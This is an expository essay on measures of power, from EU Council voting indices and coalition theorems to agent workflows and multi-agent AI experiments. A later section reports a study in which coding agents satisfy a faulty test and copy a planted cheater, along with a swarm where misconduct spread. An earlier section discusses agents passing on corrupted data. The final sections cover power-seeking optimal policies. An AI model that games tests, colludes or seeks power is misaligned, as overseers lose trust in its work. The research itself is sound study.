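Elections provide a direct test of the coin-toss assumption. If every citizen tossed a coin, the chance that one vote decides an election would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, so a district 100 times larger would give each voter a tenth of the chance. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, compared this prediction with election results from the United States and Europe and found that the chance shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of voters, so the larger district gives each voter about a hundredth of the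 chance. The coin-toss model predicts too many close results in large electorates, because millions of independent tosses almost always split nearly evenly and real electorates often don't. This seems to me decisive against using the model to compare citizens in districts of different sizes. It is weaker evidence about a council of six governments, where there are few voters and the main problem is who votes with whom.

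The Shapley–Shubik index instead assumes that every possible number of Yes votes is equally likely. With six countries, the probability of a unanimous Yes is then 1/7, compared with 1/64 if each country tosses a coin, and the probability that a proposal passes is 35 per cent instead of 22. The two indices nearly agree about the Council of 1958, but they can differ a great deal when a few voters have large weights and many have tiny ones. Felsenthal and Machover cite a study by Leech of large companies with shareholdings like this, in which the Banzhaf index matched expert opinion about the large shareholders' power much better than the Shapley–Shubik index did.

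Felsenthal and Machover think the two indices also answer different questions. The Penrose measure is about influence over whether a proposal passes. They read the Shapley–Shubik index as an estimate of a voter's share in a fixed prize that the winners divide. Coleman had objected that most votes have no such prize, because a law applies to everybody and the winning side can't divide it. His exception was a party convention, where the winning candidate has jobs to hand out. The EU's Council of Ministers, which grew out of the 1958 Council, may be a mixed case. Antonakakis and colleagues cite a finding by Kauppi and Widgrén that voting power explains almost 90 per cent of the variation in member states' budget shares between 1976 and 2001. But larger countries have more votes and may receive more money for other reasons, so the correlation alone doesn't show that voting power caused the differences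 in budget shares.

### Why ignore what the members want?

Defenders of these indices mostly accept that real governments don't vote at random, but argue that an index of the rules should leave out current preferences. Leech imagines voting weights that took account of alliances. France would get fewer votes because it tends to side with Germany, Britain would get more because it tends to vote independently, and nobody would know how many votes to give a new member.

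Felsenthal and Machover add two other uses for the coin-toss figure. It can serve as a benchmark, so that the gap between it and a measure of actual power shows how much alliances and diplomacy matter. They also consider it the best available estimate of power over the long run, when nobody can predict the issues or the members' views. The benchmark argument is more convincing, because the long-run argument holds only if alliances are also unpredictable, and neighbours with similar economies may vote together for decades.

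The defenders disagree about whether they need the coins. Leech argues that each combination of votes counts once simply because every member has the right to vote either way. Discussing a similar argument by Banzhaf, Felsenthal and Machover object that without some assumption about probability there is no reason to give every combination the same weight. They rely on the principle that possibilities are equally likely when nothing favours one over another, which the economist Max Albert called discredited. Felsenthal and Machover answer that the principle produces contradictions only when there are infinitely many possibilities. A council of six has only 64 possible combinations of votes, so the measure is coherent, though it still isn't a forecast.

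### From a vote to a workflow

The same indices apply wherever some groups can bring about a result and others cannot. In *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues use them for work divided among several agents. They have in mind organisations that hand some of their tasks to AI systems.

They describe a workflow as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. A step can happen when the places that feed it hold enough tokens. It uses up those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow. The analyst then lists which agents can carry out each step. A group "wins" if there is at least one route from start to finish on which every step can be done by someone in the group, just as a group in the council wins if it can pass a proposal.

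In one of their examples, a job splits into two branches, and both must be finished before the results are merged. Any of three agents can split the job or merge the results. Agents 1 and 2 can each do branch A, but only agent 3 can do branch B. A group therefore needs agent 3 and at least one of the others to complete the job, so the winning groups are {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}.

Agent 3 is decisive in all three winning coalitions. Agent 1 is decisive only in {1, 3}, and agent 2 only in {2, 3}. The counts for agents 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 1, 1 and 3, which add up to 5, so their Banzhaf indices are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The Shapley–Shubik index is calculated over the six orders in which the agents can arrive. Agent 3 is pivotal in the four orders where it comes second or third. If it comes first, whichever agent comes next is pivotal, which gives agents 1 and 2 one order each. The Shapley–Shubik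 indices are therefore 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

Marino and colleagues compare these with two indices of their own. The *usability index* measures how large a part each agent can play in the steps of a run, and agents who can do the same step share the credit for it. The *gatekeeper index* gives credit for steps that make later steps possible. A step earns credit for each later step whose nearest unavoidable predecessor it is. The table gives the scores of agents 1, 2 and 3, in that order, for the split job and for two simple chains of three steps.

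| Workflow | Usability | Gatekeeper | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split job, only agent 3 can do branch B | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 |
| Chain, only agent 1 can do the last step | 0.41, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Chain, agent 3 drops out after step one and agent 2 after step two | 0.45, 0.34, 0.20 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.17 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

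The gatekeeper index does not detect agent 3's monopoly in the split job, because everything there depends on the opening split, which all three agents can do, and neither branch is the only way forward from it. It also does not detect a monopoly on the last step of a chain, because nothing comes after that step. The voting indices detect both monopolies but give the same scores for the two chains. In each chain, agent 1 can do the whole job alone and nobody can finish without it, so agent 2's ability to help does not affect the scores. Usability distinguishes the two chains but makes agent 1's monopoly look like a modest advantage.

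### A table-football team

Marino and colleagues then tried the four indices on a simplified game of table football. The ball starts with a defender, and players can pass it only to the next zone, from defence to midfield and from midfield to attack. Only attackers can score. Passes and shots succeed with fixed probabilities, so a group's value is its chance of scoring rather than a yes or no. The scores below are for a single defender, midfielder and attacker, in that order.

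| Formation | Usability | Gatekeeper | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-3 | 0.306, 0.056, 0.037 | 0.250, 0.100, 0 | 0.165, 0.060, 0.123 |
| 4-4-2 | 0.153, 0.069, 0.056 | 0.125, 0.125, 0 | 0.052, 0.086, 0.224 |
| 4-3-3 | 0.153, 0.093, 0.037 | 0.125, 0.167, 0 | 0.054, 0.126, 0.135 |

Usability favours defenders in every formation. With one player in each zone, the scores are 0.61 for the defender, 0.28 for the midfielder and 0.11 for the attacker. The defender scores highest because the calculation includes unfinished attacks. The defender takes the only step of an attack that stops after one pass, half the steps of an attack that stops after two, and a third of the steps of a complete one. The average of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 is 0.61. The attacker appears only in the complete attack. Usability therefore describes reasonably well who touches the ball, but it is a poor measure of who determines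 whether the team scores.

Marino and colleagues conclude from the voting indices that attackers are the bottleneck. This holds for 4-4-2, where an attacker scores more than four times as much as a defender, but in 2-5-3 each of the two defenders scores higher than each attacker. A player's Shapley–Shubik score seems to depend mostly on how few teammates share the player's zone.

Adding an opposing team lowers the value of attackers. In a 4-3-3 side playing alone, an attacker has a slightly higher Shapley–Shubik score than a midfielder. Against a 3-5-2 side, the midfielder scores higher, with 0.080 to the attacker's 0.075. The usability scores don't change, because they don't account for how likely a pass is to succeed.

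The voting indices take a lot of computation, since twenty agents can form about a million groups and forty can form about a trillion. Marino and colleagues consider these indices unsuitable for workflows of realistic size. The running time of their own two indices grew slowly or not at all as they added players.

### One number for concentration

Marino and colleagues use the *Gini index*, which economists apply to incomes, to summarise how unevenly power is spread among agents. It is based on a curve showing the share of total power held by the least powerful tenth of agents, the least powerful fifth and so on. If all agents have equal power, the curve is a straight diagonal. The Gini index is twice the area between that diagonal and the curve, so it is 0 under perfect equality. With n agents, its maximum is 1 − 1/n, which it reaches when one agent has all the power.

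For the split job, the Gini index can be at most 0.67, and its value depends heavily on which power index supplies the shares. It is 0.33 with Shapley–Shubik scores, 0.27 with Banzhaf scores, 0.07 with usability scores and 0 with gatekeeper scores. A claim that power in a workflow is "concentrated" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of power was measured.

In the 1958 Council, the Gini index was 0.23 for the votes and 0.26 for the Banzhaf shares, mainly because Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. Under unanimity, the index for the Banzhaf shares would be 0, although each country would be decisive in only one of the 32 ways the other five could vote. The Gini index also measures departure from equality among members, which is a doubtful baseline when one member represents 310,000 people and another 54 million. Antonakakis and colleagues use a related measure,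 the *power gradient*, which is 0 when every country has equal power and 1 when each country's share of power equals its share of the population.

### Finishing a task and spoiling it

A group wins in the workflow game if it can complete the task. Suppose three agents can each do every step. Any of them can then finish the task alone, and none can stop it by refusing to work. If the task instead has three steps, with a different agent needed for each, no agent can finish it alone and any agent can stop it by refusing. In both workflows, every agent has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3, a Banzhaf index of 1/3 and a Penrose measure of 1/4.

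Coleman's measures would distinguish the two workflows. In the first, each agent has a power to initiate of 1 and a power to prevent of 1/7. In the second, these values are reversed. Anyone using voting indices to check whether an organisation depends dangerously on one agent should probably report Coleman's two measures as well.

Even Coleman's pair of measures covers only refusal. *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) criticises voting indices because a player can only be in a group or out of it, and proposes a model in which players can also act against one another. The workflow model also leaves out such opposition. It treats failure as chance and assumes that agents do their steps whenever they get the opportunity. Marino and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may not share the organisation's goals. In the job that any of the three agents can finish alone, an agent could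 ruin the result by taking a step first and deliberately passing on corrupted data, even though either of the other two could have done that step properly.

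## A small bloc in a large population

We could list every way the votes of six countries might divide, but thousands of voters can divide in too many ways to list. Listing them is also unnecessary, because large numbers of independent votes follow a predictable pattern in which they mostly cancel out and leave a narrow margin. A group far too small to guarantee a result can therefore decide most results, as long as the others vote independently.

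A group's *influence* on a voting rule is the chance that the group can still decide the result either way after everyone else has voted at random. The influence of a group Q on a rule f is usually written I_Q(f), as in Meka's *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (2015). For a single voter, influence is the Penrose measure.

A group's influence may come from only some of its members. If one voter decides every outcome, every group that includes her has an influence of 1. *KKL theorem for the influence of a set of variables* (2024) introduces a stricter quantity, *joint influence*, which counts only the cases where the result still depends on every member of the group. A group of that voter and nine others has a joint influence of 0.

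The definition also lets the group see the other votes before it chooses its own. This is no advantage under majority rule, because members who want Yes can simply vote Yes. But if Yes wins when the number of Yes votes is odd, whoever votes last always decides the outcome, while someone who votes without seeing the others' coin tosses can't change the odds. Influence is thus a kind of averaged beta power, since it measures how often the group has one reply that produces Yes and another that produces No.

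### 101 voters out of 10,001

Suppose 10,001 people decide by majority and 101 of them agree to vote alike. A bloc needs 5,001 members to guarantee the result, so this one has no guaranteed control. But if the other 9,900 vote by coin toss, the bloc decides the result about 69 per cent of the time.

If each outside Yes counts as +1 and each No as −1, the sum of the outside votes is the lead for Yes. The bloc can overturn this lead if it is 100 or less in either direction. Squaring the lead gives 9,900 squares, each equal to 1, plus the products of every pair of different votes. Each product is as likely to be −1 as +1, so the products average zero. The average squared lead is therefore 9,900, and the standard deviation of the lead, a measure of its typical size, is √9,900, or about 99.5.

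The lead closely follows a bell curve, and a quantity that does so falls within one standard deviation of its average about 68 per cent of the time. The bloc can overturn slightly more than one standard deviation, which brings the figure to 69. For a bloc of k among n voters, the influence is approximately

2Φ(k / √(n − k)) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the chance that a bell-curve quantity with average 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z.

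| Members of the bloc | Share of voters | How often the bloc decides | How often it gets the result it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 50.4% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 9% | 54% |
| 51 | 0.5% | 39% | 70% |
| 101 | 1% | 69% | 84% |
| 201 | 2% | 96% | 98% |
| 301 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 5,001 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A bloc's influence grows in proportion to its size at first, then levels off. The separate Penrose measures of the 101 members add up to 0.81, more than the 0.69 they have as a bloc. France, Germany and Belgium likewise lost some influence by combining.

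As the electorate grows, a bloc needs a smaller share of it to have the same influence. Among a million voters, about 1,000 people, or 0.1%, have roughly the same influence as 101 among 10,001. *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025) states that the number of voters someone must bribe to be fairly confident of a result is proportional to √n, where n is the number of voters.

The figure of 69 per cent depends heavily on the coins being fair. If each of the 9,900 votes Yes with a probability of 52 per cent, the average lead is 396 votes and the bloc of 101 decides the outcome only about 0.15 per cent of the time. If instead every possible number of outside Yes votes is equally likely, as the Shapley–Shubik index assumes, the bloc is decisive in 101 of the 9,901 possible totals, or 1.02 per cent, which is almost exactly its share of the electorate. Gelman and colleagues found that large electorates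 split evenly much less often than coin tosses do, so 69 per cent is a poor guide to a national election.

### Rules that resist small blocs

A network of computers may need to agree on a random bit, like a shared coin toss, even though some of the machines are faulty or hostile. Each honest machine broadcasts a random bit, and a fixed rule combines all the bits into one. The hostile machines can coordinate, and they broadcast last. Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, asked which rules give such groups the least influence. Letting one machine decide is the worst choice. Majority rule is better, and Ben-Or and Linial found rules that improve on it.

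Applying majority rule in layers limits the influence of a small bloc. Suppose 6,561 voters (3⁸) are split into groups of three, each group takes a majority vote, and the results are grouped and voted on in the same way until eight layers are complete. A voter affects the final result only if the other two votes are split at every layer, which has a probability of 1/2⁸, or 1/256. Under ordinary majority rule with the same number of voters, the probability is about 1/100. Under the layered rule, a bloc's influence never exceeds the sum of its members' influences, so 65 people can decide the result at most about a quarter of the time, compared with 58 per cent under ordinary majority rule.

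However, the layers let a much smaller bloc guarantee the result. It needs two of the three groups at every layer, which takes only 2⁸ = 256 well-placed people, or 4 per cent of the voters, compared with 3,281 under ordinary majority rule. The layered rule is a good choice for a designer who expects a few faulty machines at random positions, but perhaps not for one who expects an attacker to pick the positions and fears a complete takeover more than an occasional bias.

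Ben-Or and Linial's other well-known rule, called *tribes*, has the same weakness in a more extreme form. The voters belong to small tribes, and the result is Yes if at least one tribe votes Yes unanimously. With 710 tribes of ten, Yes wins almost exactly half the time. One voter matters only if the other nine in the tribe all vote Yes and no other tribe is unanimous, which happens about once in a thousand votes, a tenth as often as under majority rule. But any tribe can guarantee Yes with its ten votes out of 7,100, while guaranteeing No takes one member of each tribe, or 710 people.

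### A limit on every rule

In 1988 Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved that every balanced rule for n voters gives at least one voter an influence of order log n / n or more. A rule is balanced if Yes and No are equally likely when everyone tosses a coin. Cherniavsky and Rudra (2005) record in *More on the influence of variables on boolean functions*, their notes on a lecture by Linial, that each voter's influence under tribes is also of order log n / n. No balanced rule can therefore make every voter much less influential than tribes does.

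Their result about blocs follows from fixing influential votes one at a time. Under a rule where an extra Yes vote never hurts Yes, fixing the most influential voter's vote at Yes raises the chance of a Yes by half that voter's influence. The same step is then repeated with the most influential remaining voter. Each step adds an amount of order log n / n, so after a number of steps of order n / log n the chance of Yes is close to 1.

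Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026) give the exact form in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*. For any fixed error ε and either result, there is a bloc of at most C·n / log n of the n voters that can produce that result with probability at least 1 − ε, where C depends on ε but not on n. The bloc's share of the population therefore tends to zero as n grows, but slowly, because squaring n only halves 1 / log n. Without the factor C, the share would be about 11 per cent for 10,000 voters and 5 per cent for a billion.

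The theorem is about the best-placed bloc. In the tribes example, ten people who form a tribe can guarantee Yes, while ten people from ten different tribes have hardly any influence. Someone who wants to exploit the theorem needs to know the voting rule and recruit the right voters.

Miklós Ajtai and Linial showed in *The influence of large coalitions* (1993) that a rule can come close to this limit. For any small δ there is a constant c such that no bloc of up to c·n / (log n)² voters can change the probability of either result by more than δ. Their rule divides the same population into tribes in many different ways, and Yes wins only if every division contains a tribe that votes Yes unanimously, so controlling one tribe is no longer enough to force Yes. A bloc can still force No by placing one member in each tribe of a single division, but this takes on the order of n / log n people, and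 Kahn, Kalai and Linial's theorem already shows that no rule can resist blocs of that size.

Ajtai and Linial proved that suitable divisions exist but gave no efficient way to find them. Meka found one in 2015, for a rule whose chance of Yes is between 0.4 and 0.6. In *Resilient functions* (2024), Ivanov and Viola simplified the construction and brought the chance of Yes much closer to one half. They also extended it to voters who all lean towards the same side by the same amount. They call closing the gap between n / (log n)² and n / log n a long-standing open problem, and Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani still give the same two figures in September 2026.

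These rates describe what happens as n grows and omit constants that matter in practice. For a million voters, n / (log n)² is about 5,200, while the corresponding figure for majority in layers, n to the power 0.63, is about 6,100. These figures are so close that the omitted constants could decide which rule is safer at that size, although Ajtai and Linial's must be safer once n is large enough.

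### Changing the conditions

The theorem assumes that each voter chooses between two options by tossing a fair coin, and votes once. Researchers have since relaxed each of these assumptions, with rather different results.

The result about blocs depends on how many options each voter has. In 1992 Jean Bourgain and Yitzhak Katznelson joined Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial, who had proved the original theorem, in extending the result about single voters to ballots with any number of options, with Yes and No still the only outcomes. They added that the result about blocs carried over too. Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, recalls discovering as a first-year graduate student, the evening before he was due to present their paper, that one of its examples refuted this.

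In one version of the example, each of 1,000 voters picks a number from 0 to 999. The result is Yes if nobody picks 0, which has a probability of 37 per cent. Any voter can force No by picking 0, so everyone has what Coleman calls the power to prevent. Almost nobody has what he calls the power to initiate. Even a bloc of 100 can raise the chance of Yes only to 41 per cent, because each of the other 900 must still avoid 0.

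Friedgut conjectured in 2004 that some small bloc can always force at least one of the two results. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved this in September 2026, with a bloc of order n / √(log n) regardless of how many options the voters have. Within weeks, GPT-6 Astra found a simpler proof with a better bound of order n / (ε log n), after Friedgut suggested two earlier results it might use. For a fixed error ε, this matches the rate for ballots with two options, except that the bloc cannot choose which result it can force.

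*Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (2019) extends the limit to voters who each have a different, known probability of voting Yes. The bloc in this case is slightly larger, of order n log log n / log n. Again, it can force one of the results but can't necessarily choose which. That fits the earlier calculation, where the other voters each favoured Yes by 52 to 48. A bloc of 101 that wanted No could do almost nothing, but one that wanted Yes would nearly always get it.

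The assumption that the rule is balanced also matters. *Influential Coalitions for Boolean Functions I* (2024) constructs rules under which Yes is extremely unlikely and even a bloc of almost half the voters has a negligible chance of forcing it. Constitutions that are very hard to amend are loosely analogous, since they protect the status quo against a large minority by making change rare for everybody.

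Voting rules can resist only much smaller blocs if an attacker can choose whom to corrupt while the votes are coming in. *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited*, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Park, reports that Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks proved majority rule essentially optimal in this setting when each player sends only one bit. No such rule can resist blocs larger than order √n, so more sophisticated rules lose their advantage over majority rule.

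Adding rounds can instead limit a small bloc's influence. In *Coin-flipping games immune against linear-sized coalitions*, Alon and Naor proved that in some games with many rounds, no bloc with a share c of the players can influence the result with probability greater than a constant times c. In such a game, a bloc of 1 per cent has an influence at most of the order of 1 per cent, however many players there are. *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (2025) shows that, when each of n players sends one bit per round, resisting a constant share of bad players takes close to log* n rounds. Here log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n (to base 2) before reaching 1 or less. Few rounds are needed, since log* n is only 5 for a number with almost 20,000 digits.

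### When the others respond

Each of these theorems assumes that honest players choose their bits at random and independently of one another. But people and software agents often copy what they see, and when they do, a bloc can change other votes as well as cast its own.

Even a little copying can make a small bloc much more likely to get the result it wants. In the earlier example of a bloc of 101 among 10,001 voters, suppose each of the other 9,900 has a 1 per cent chance of copying the bloc and otherwise tosses a coin. On average, 99 of them copy the bloc, which nearly doubles its effective size and raises its chance of getting the result it wants from 84 to 98 per cent. The bloc still can't guarantee that result, because the others could stop copying it.

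*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied copying in populations of language models that played a naming game. At each step, the program picked two agents at random, and each of them chose a letter from a list. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise both lost 50. Each agent's prompt showed its most recent rounds, usually five, and never mentioned a wider population. With 24 agents and ten letters, every population eventually settled on a single letter, in most cases within 15 rounds per agent.

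They then reduced the list to Q and M. An agent with no history chose each about half the time, but the populations strongly favoured M because of how agents reacted to mixed experience. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With Q and M swapped, an agent chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Testing single agents with no history would not have revealed this preference.

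To measure what a bloc could do, Ashery and colleagues started with a population in which every agent remembered only one letter, and added committed agents that always played the other. They counted the letter as overturned when 95 per cent of recent rounds ended in a match.

| Model | Population | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
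|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 40 of 40 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 40 of 40 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 26 of 40 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 36 of 40 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The runs in the third column all had 24 agents. Earlier experiments with people, using a similar design, put the tipping point at about 25 per cent. Here the critical size of a bloc varies too widely to be described by a single percentage. It depends on the model and, for three of the four models, on which letter the bloc opposes. The comparison between models is rough, because the Llama 3 test used a larger population and a shorter memory than the others, and three runs per condition instead of ten.

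The zero in the table is a reason to be cautious about the other figures. Llama 3.1 populations that started on Q moved to M with no committed agents. Five planted agents playing M would have seemed powerful, but in Barry's terms they would have been lucky, because the population would have switched without them. Luck may also explain, to a lesser extent, the success of the single agent that overturned Q among 48 Llama 3 agents. That agent did make a difference, since the population stayed on Q without it, but it was pushing towards the letter that the model already tended to choose.

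Evidence of control must show that the same bloc can bring the population to either outcome. Among Llama 3.1 agents that start on M, a bloc of ten passes this test, but a bloc of nine does not. The bloc of ten can overturn M by playing Q or leave M in place by playing M. For populations that start on Q, one would also need to know how many agents it takes to keep Q in place, which the experiment did not measure.

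The committed agents were not deliberately exercising control either, because the experimenters placed them in the population and fixed their answers. They neither chose a target nor adjusted to what the others did. The thresholds are better evidence of what a person who can insert agents into a population might achieve. But they were measured using meaningless letters, where an agent loses nothing by switching once its partners have switched.

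### One cheater among 256

Copying an arbitrary letter breaks no rule, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents would also copy something their instructions forbade. Vaid gave coding agents problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. Agents could honestly submit the correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer it required. Passing a check this way without doing the task properly is called *reward hacking*.

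The largest of the 17 experiments used 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code, and left the remaining 191 to decide for themselves. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

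These figures are strong evidence that cheating spread between neighbours, but much weaker evidence of the planted agent's power. Only six agents could see its code in the first round, and 11 per cent of 191 is about 21, so most of the early cheats must have had another cause. Vaid found a likely one in a separate experiment, where 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test and none did when they could see nobody's work. Every network contained a planted cheater, so there was no network without one for comparison. On a second problem, which supplied a third of the submissions, none of the other agents cheated despite the planted one.

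The gap between 44 and 2 per cent may also overstate the effect of having a cheating neighbour. Vaid placed the first cheater, but after that, which agents had cheating neighbours depended on how the cheating developed. Agents in later rounds, or in networks where nobody warned against cheating, were more likely both to have a cheating neighbour and to cheat.

His smaller experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, because he controlled what each agent saw. Adding one teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted, to a shared record raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A bloc of cheaters could therefore have great influence over one population and none over another of the same size under the same rules.

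Much of the influence seems to have come from the label. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Lone agents with no cheat to copy also cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code which passed the visible tests would count as accepted. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and were not told this. Whoever writes the instructions and decides what the system accepts may therefore have more control over these agents than any teammate does.

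Endorsing the cheat in the team chat did not help it spread. When the cheater endorsed its method, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 when it kept quiet. An honest agent's warning cut the number to 18. In another experiment with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Warnings worked far less well once the record showed the cheat as accepted. In that case 82 per cent of agents still cheated, compared with 20 per cent when the same cheat had no label. So a small group of honest agents can also have a lot of influence, provided it speaks before the record shows the cheat as accepted.

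As in the naming game, the cheater in the networks followed a script, and it did not have to intend for others to copy it. Outside experiments, separating influence from what agents would have done anyway is even harder. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents in which misconduct appears to have spread through a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some of those that seemed to follow the others may have cheated anyway.

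## A person and a faster-learning AI on a small grid

Each measure so far has dealt with one question, such as whether a gate opens or a proposal passes. But an agent can be in a strong position before anyone knows what it will want. Someone with savings and useful friends is well placed whether she later decides to run for office or open a bakery. POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, measures this kind of position by averaging how well an agent could do across many goals it might have.

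### POWER for one agent

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the measure for an agent that moves among a finite number of situations, called states. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a distribution D says how likely the agent is to have each reward function. Let V*(s) be the most discounted reward the agent can collect under R if it starts in state s. With a discount factor of γ,

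POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The agent cannot control where it starts, so Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward of the starting state. The weights on the later steps (γ, γ², γ³ and so on) sum to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front cancels this. POWER is therefore a reward per step, averaged over time and over goals.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A robot that has been shut down stays in one state forever and collects the same reward at every step, so its POWER is 1/2. A robot that can either stay put or move to a second state and stay there picks the state with the higher reward, which averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. A robot that can choose freely among n states and stay in the one it picks has a POWER of n/(n + 1). If the robot can visit the second state but must return on the next step, its POWER is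 (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This falls from about 2/3 for a very impatient robot to about 7/12 for a very patient one, because the patient robot gives more weight to later steps and can be in the second state only every other step.

The shut-down robot controls nothing, yet it scores 1/2. In Barry's terms this is luck, since an average state is worth 1/2 and the robot gets that without doing anything. Subtracting the starting reward removes only the luck of the first moment. Comparing scores is more informative. The robot that can choose between two states scores 1/6 more than the shut-down one, entirely because it has a choice.

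An agent's POWER also depends on how far ahead it looks. Edouard Harris calculated POWER on small grids in a series of three posts that ends with Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), *Instrumental convergence*. On a three-by-three grid, an agent can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring cell. An agent that cares only about the next step has three cells to choose from in a corner, four in the middle of a side and five in the centre, so its POWER is 0.75, 0.80 and 0.83 respectively. A patient enough agent can walk to the best of the nine cells and stay there, so its POWER is close to 0.9 wherever it starts. In a maze, Harris and simonsdsuo found that a short-sighted agent (γ = 0.01) had roughly the same POWER at every junction, whereas a far-sighted agent's POWER (γ = 0.99) was concentrated in a few cells near the middle.

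### Holding everyone else's strategy fixed

When several agents act, what one can achieve depends on the others. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 post by Jacob Stavrianos from a project that Turner mentored, uses the example of a team project. A member gets the best result the team could produce if the others carry out all of that member's orders, and the worst if they sabotage them all.

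Turner's first idea was to assume the sabotage. For each goal, he would take the most an agent could get if everyone else did their worst. He explains in a comment on Stavrianos's post that this "wasn't quite right", and that he later asked what corresponds to a state when several agents act once. With one agent, POWER describes what it could do from its current situation. In a game, the others' strategies make up that situation, so the definition should hold them fixed. A worst-case measure would also give a chess player the same score against a beginner as against a grandmaster. (The case of the AI adviser returns to the worst case, which it uses to avoid averaging over goals.)

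In the resulting definition, each player knows its own goal but may not know the others'. A strategy tells a player what to do for each goal it might have, and it may include tossing coins. For player i,

POWERᵢ = average over i's goals of [the highest expected reward i could get by choosing its own action, with the others' strategies fixed].

This counts what the player could get, even if it is currently playing something worse.

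In matching pennies, the winner scores 1 and the loser scores −1. Player 1 wins if the pennies match. Each player has only one goal, so there is no need to average over goals.

| Player 1 shows | Player 2 shows | POWER of player 1 | POWER of player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always heads | always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a fair toss | always heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| heads three times in four | a fair toss | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
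| a fair toss | a fair toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, player 1 is already winning, and player 2 could win by switching to tails. Both therefore have a POWER of 1, although they can't both win. In the last row, neither player can change their expected score of 0.

A game is *constant-sum* if the players' rewards add up to the same number c in every outcome, whatever goals they have. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Stavrianos proved that in a constant-sum game, total POWER is at least c, and that it equals c exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short:

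1. The players' expected rewards add up to c, because their actual rewards always do.
2. Each player's POWER is at least its expected reward, since POWER uses the best reply for every goal and the player's own strategy can't beat that.
3. Adding these inequalities over all the players shows that total POWER is at least c.
4. The two totals are equal only if every player's POWER equals its expected reward. Everyone must then already be playing a best reply, which is what a Nash equilibrium means.

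Total POWER can exceed c because it counts mistakes twice. When both players always show heads, player 2 is making a mistake. Player 1's POWER includes the win that this mistake allows, and player 2's POWER includes the win it would get by correcting the mistake. Stavrianos gives the example of two beginners at chess, who each have the power to win because a perfect player who replaced either one would easily beat the other.

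A player's POWER depends on how well the others play. Playing better doesn't change a player's own POWER, but it can lower the others'. Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. This holds if getting smarter means moving towards strategies that nobody can exploit, but not for every improvement. In the table, if player 1 switches from a fair toss to always showing heads against an opponent who always shows heads, player 1 wins more often, but total POWER rises from 1 to 2 because player 1 has become easy to exploit.

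### Is the theorem obvious?

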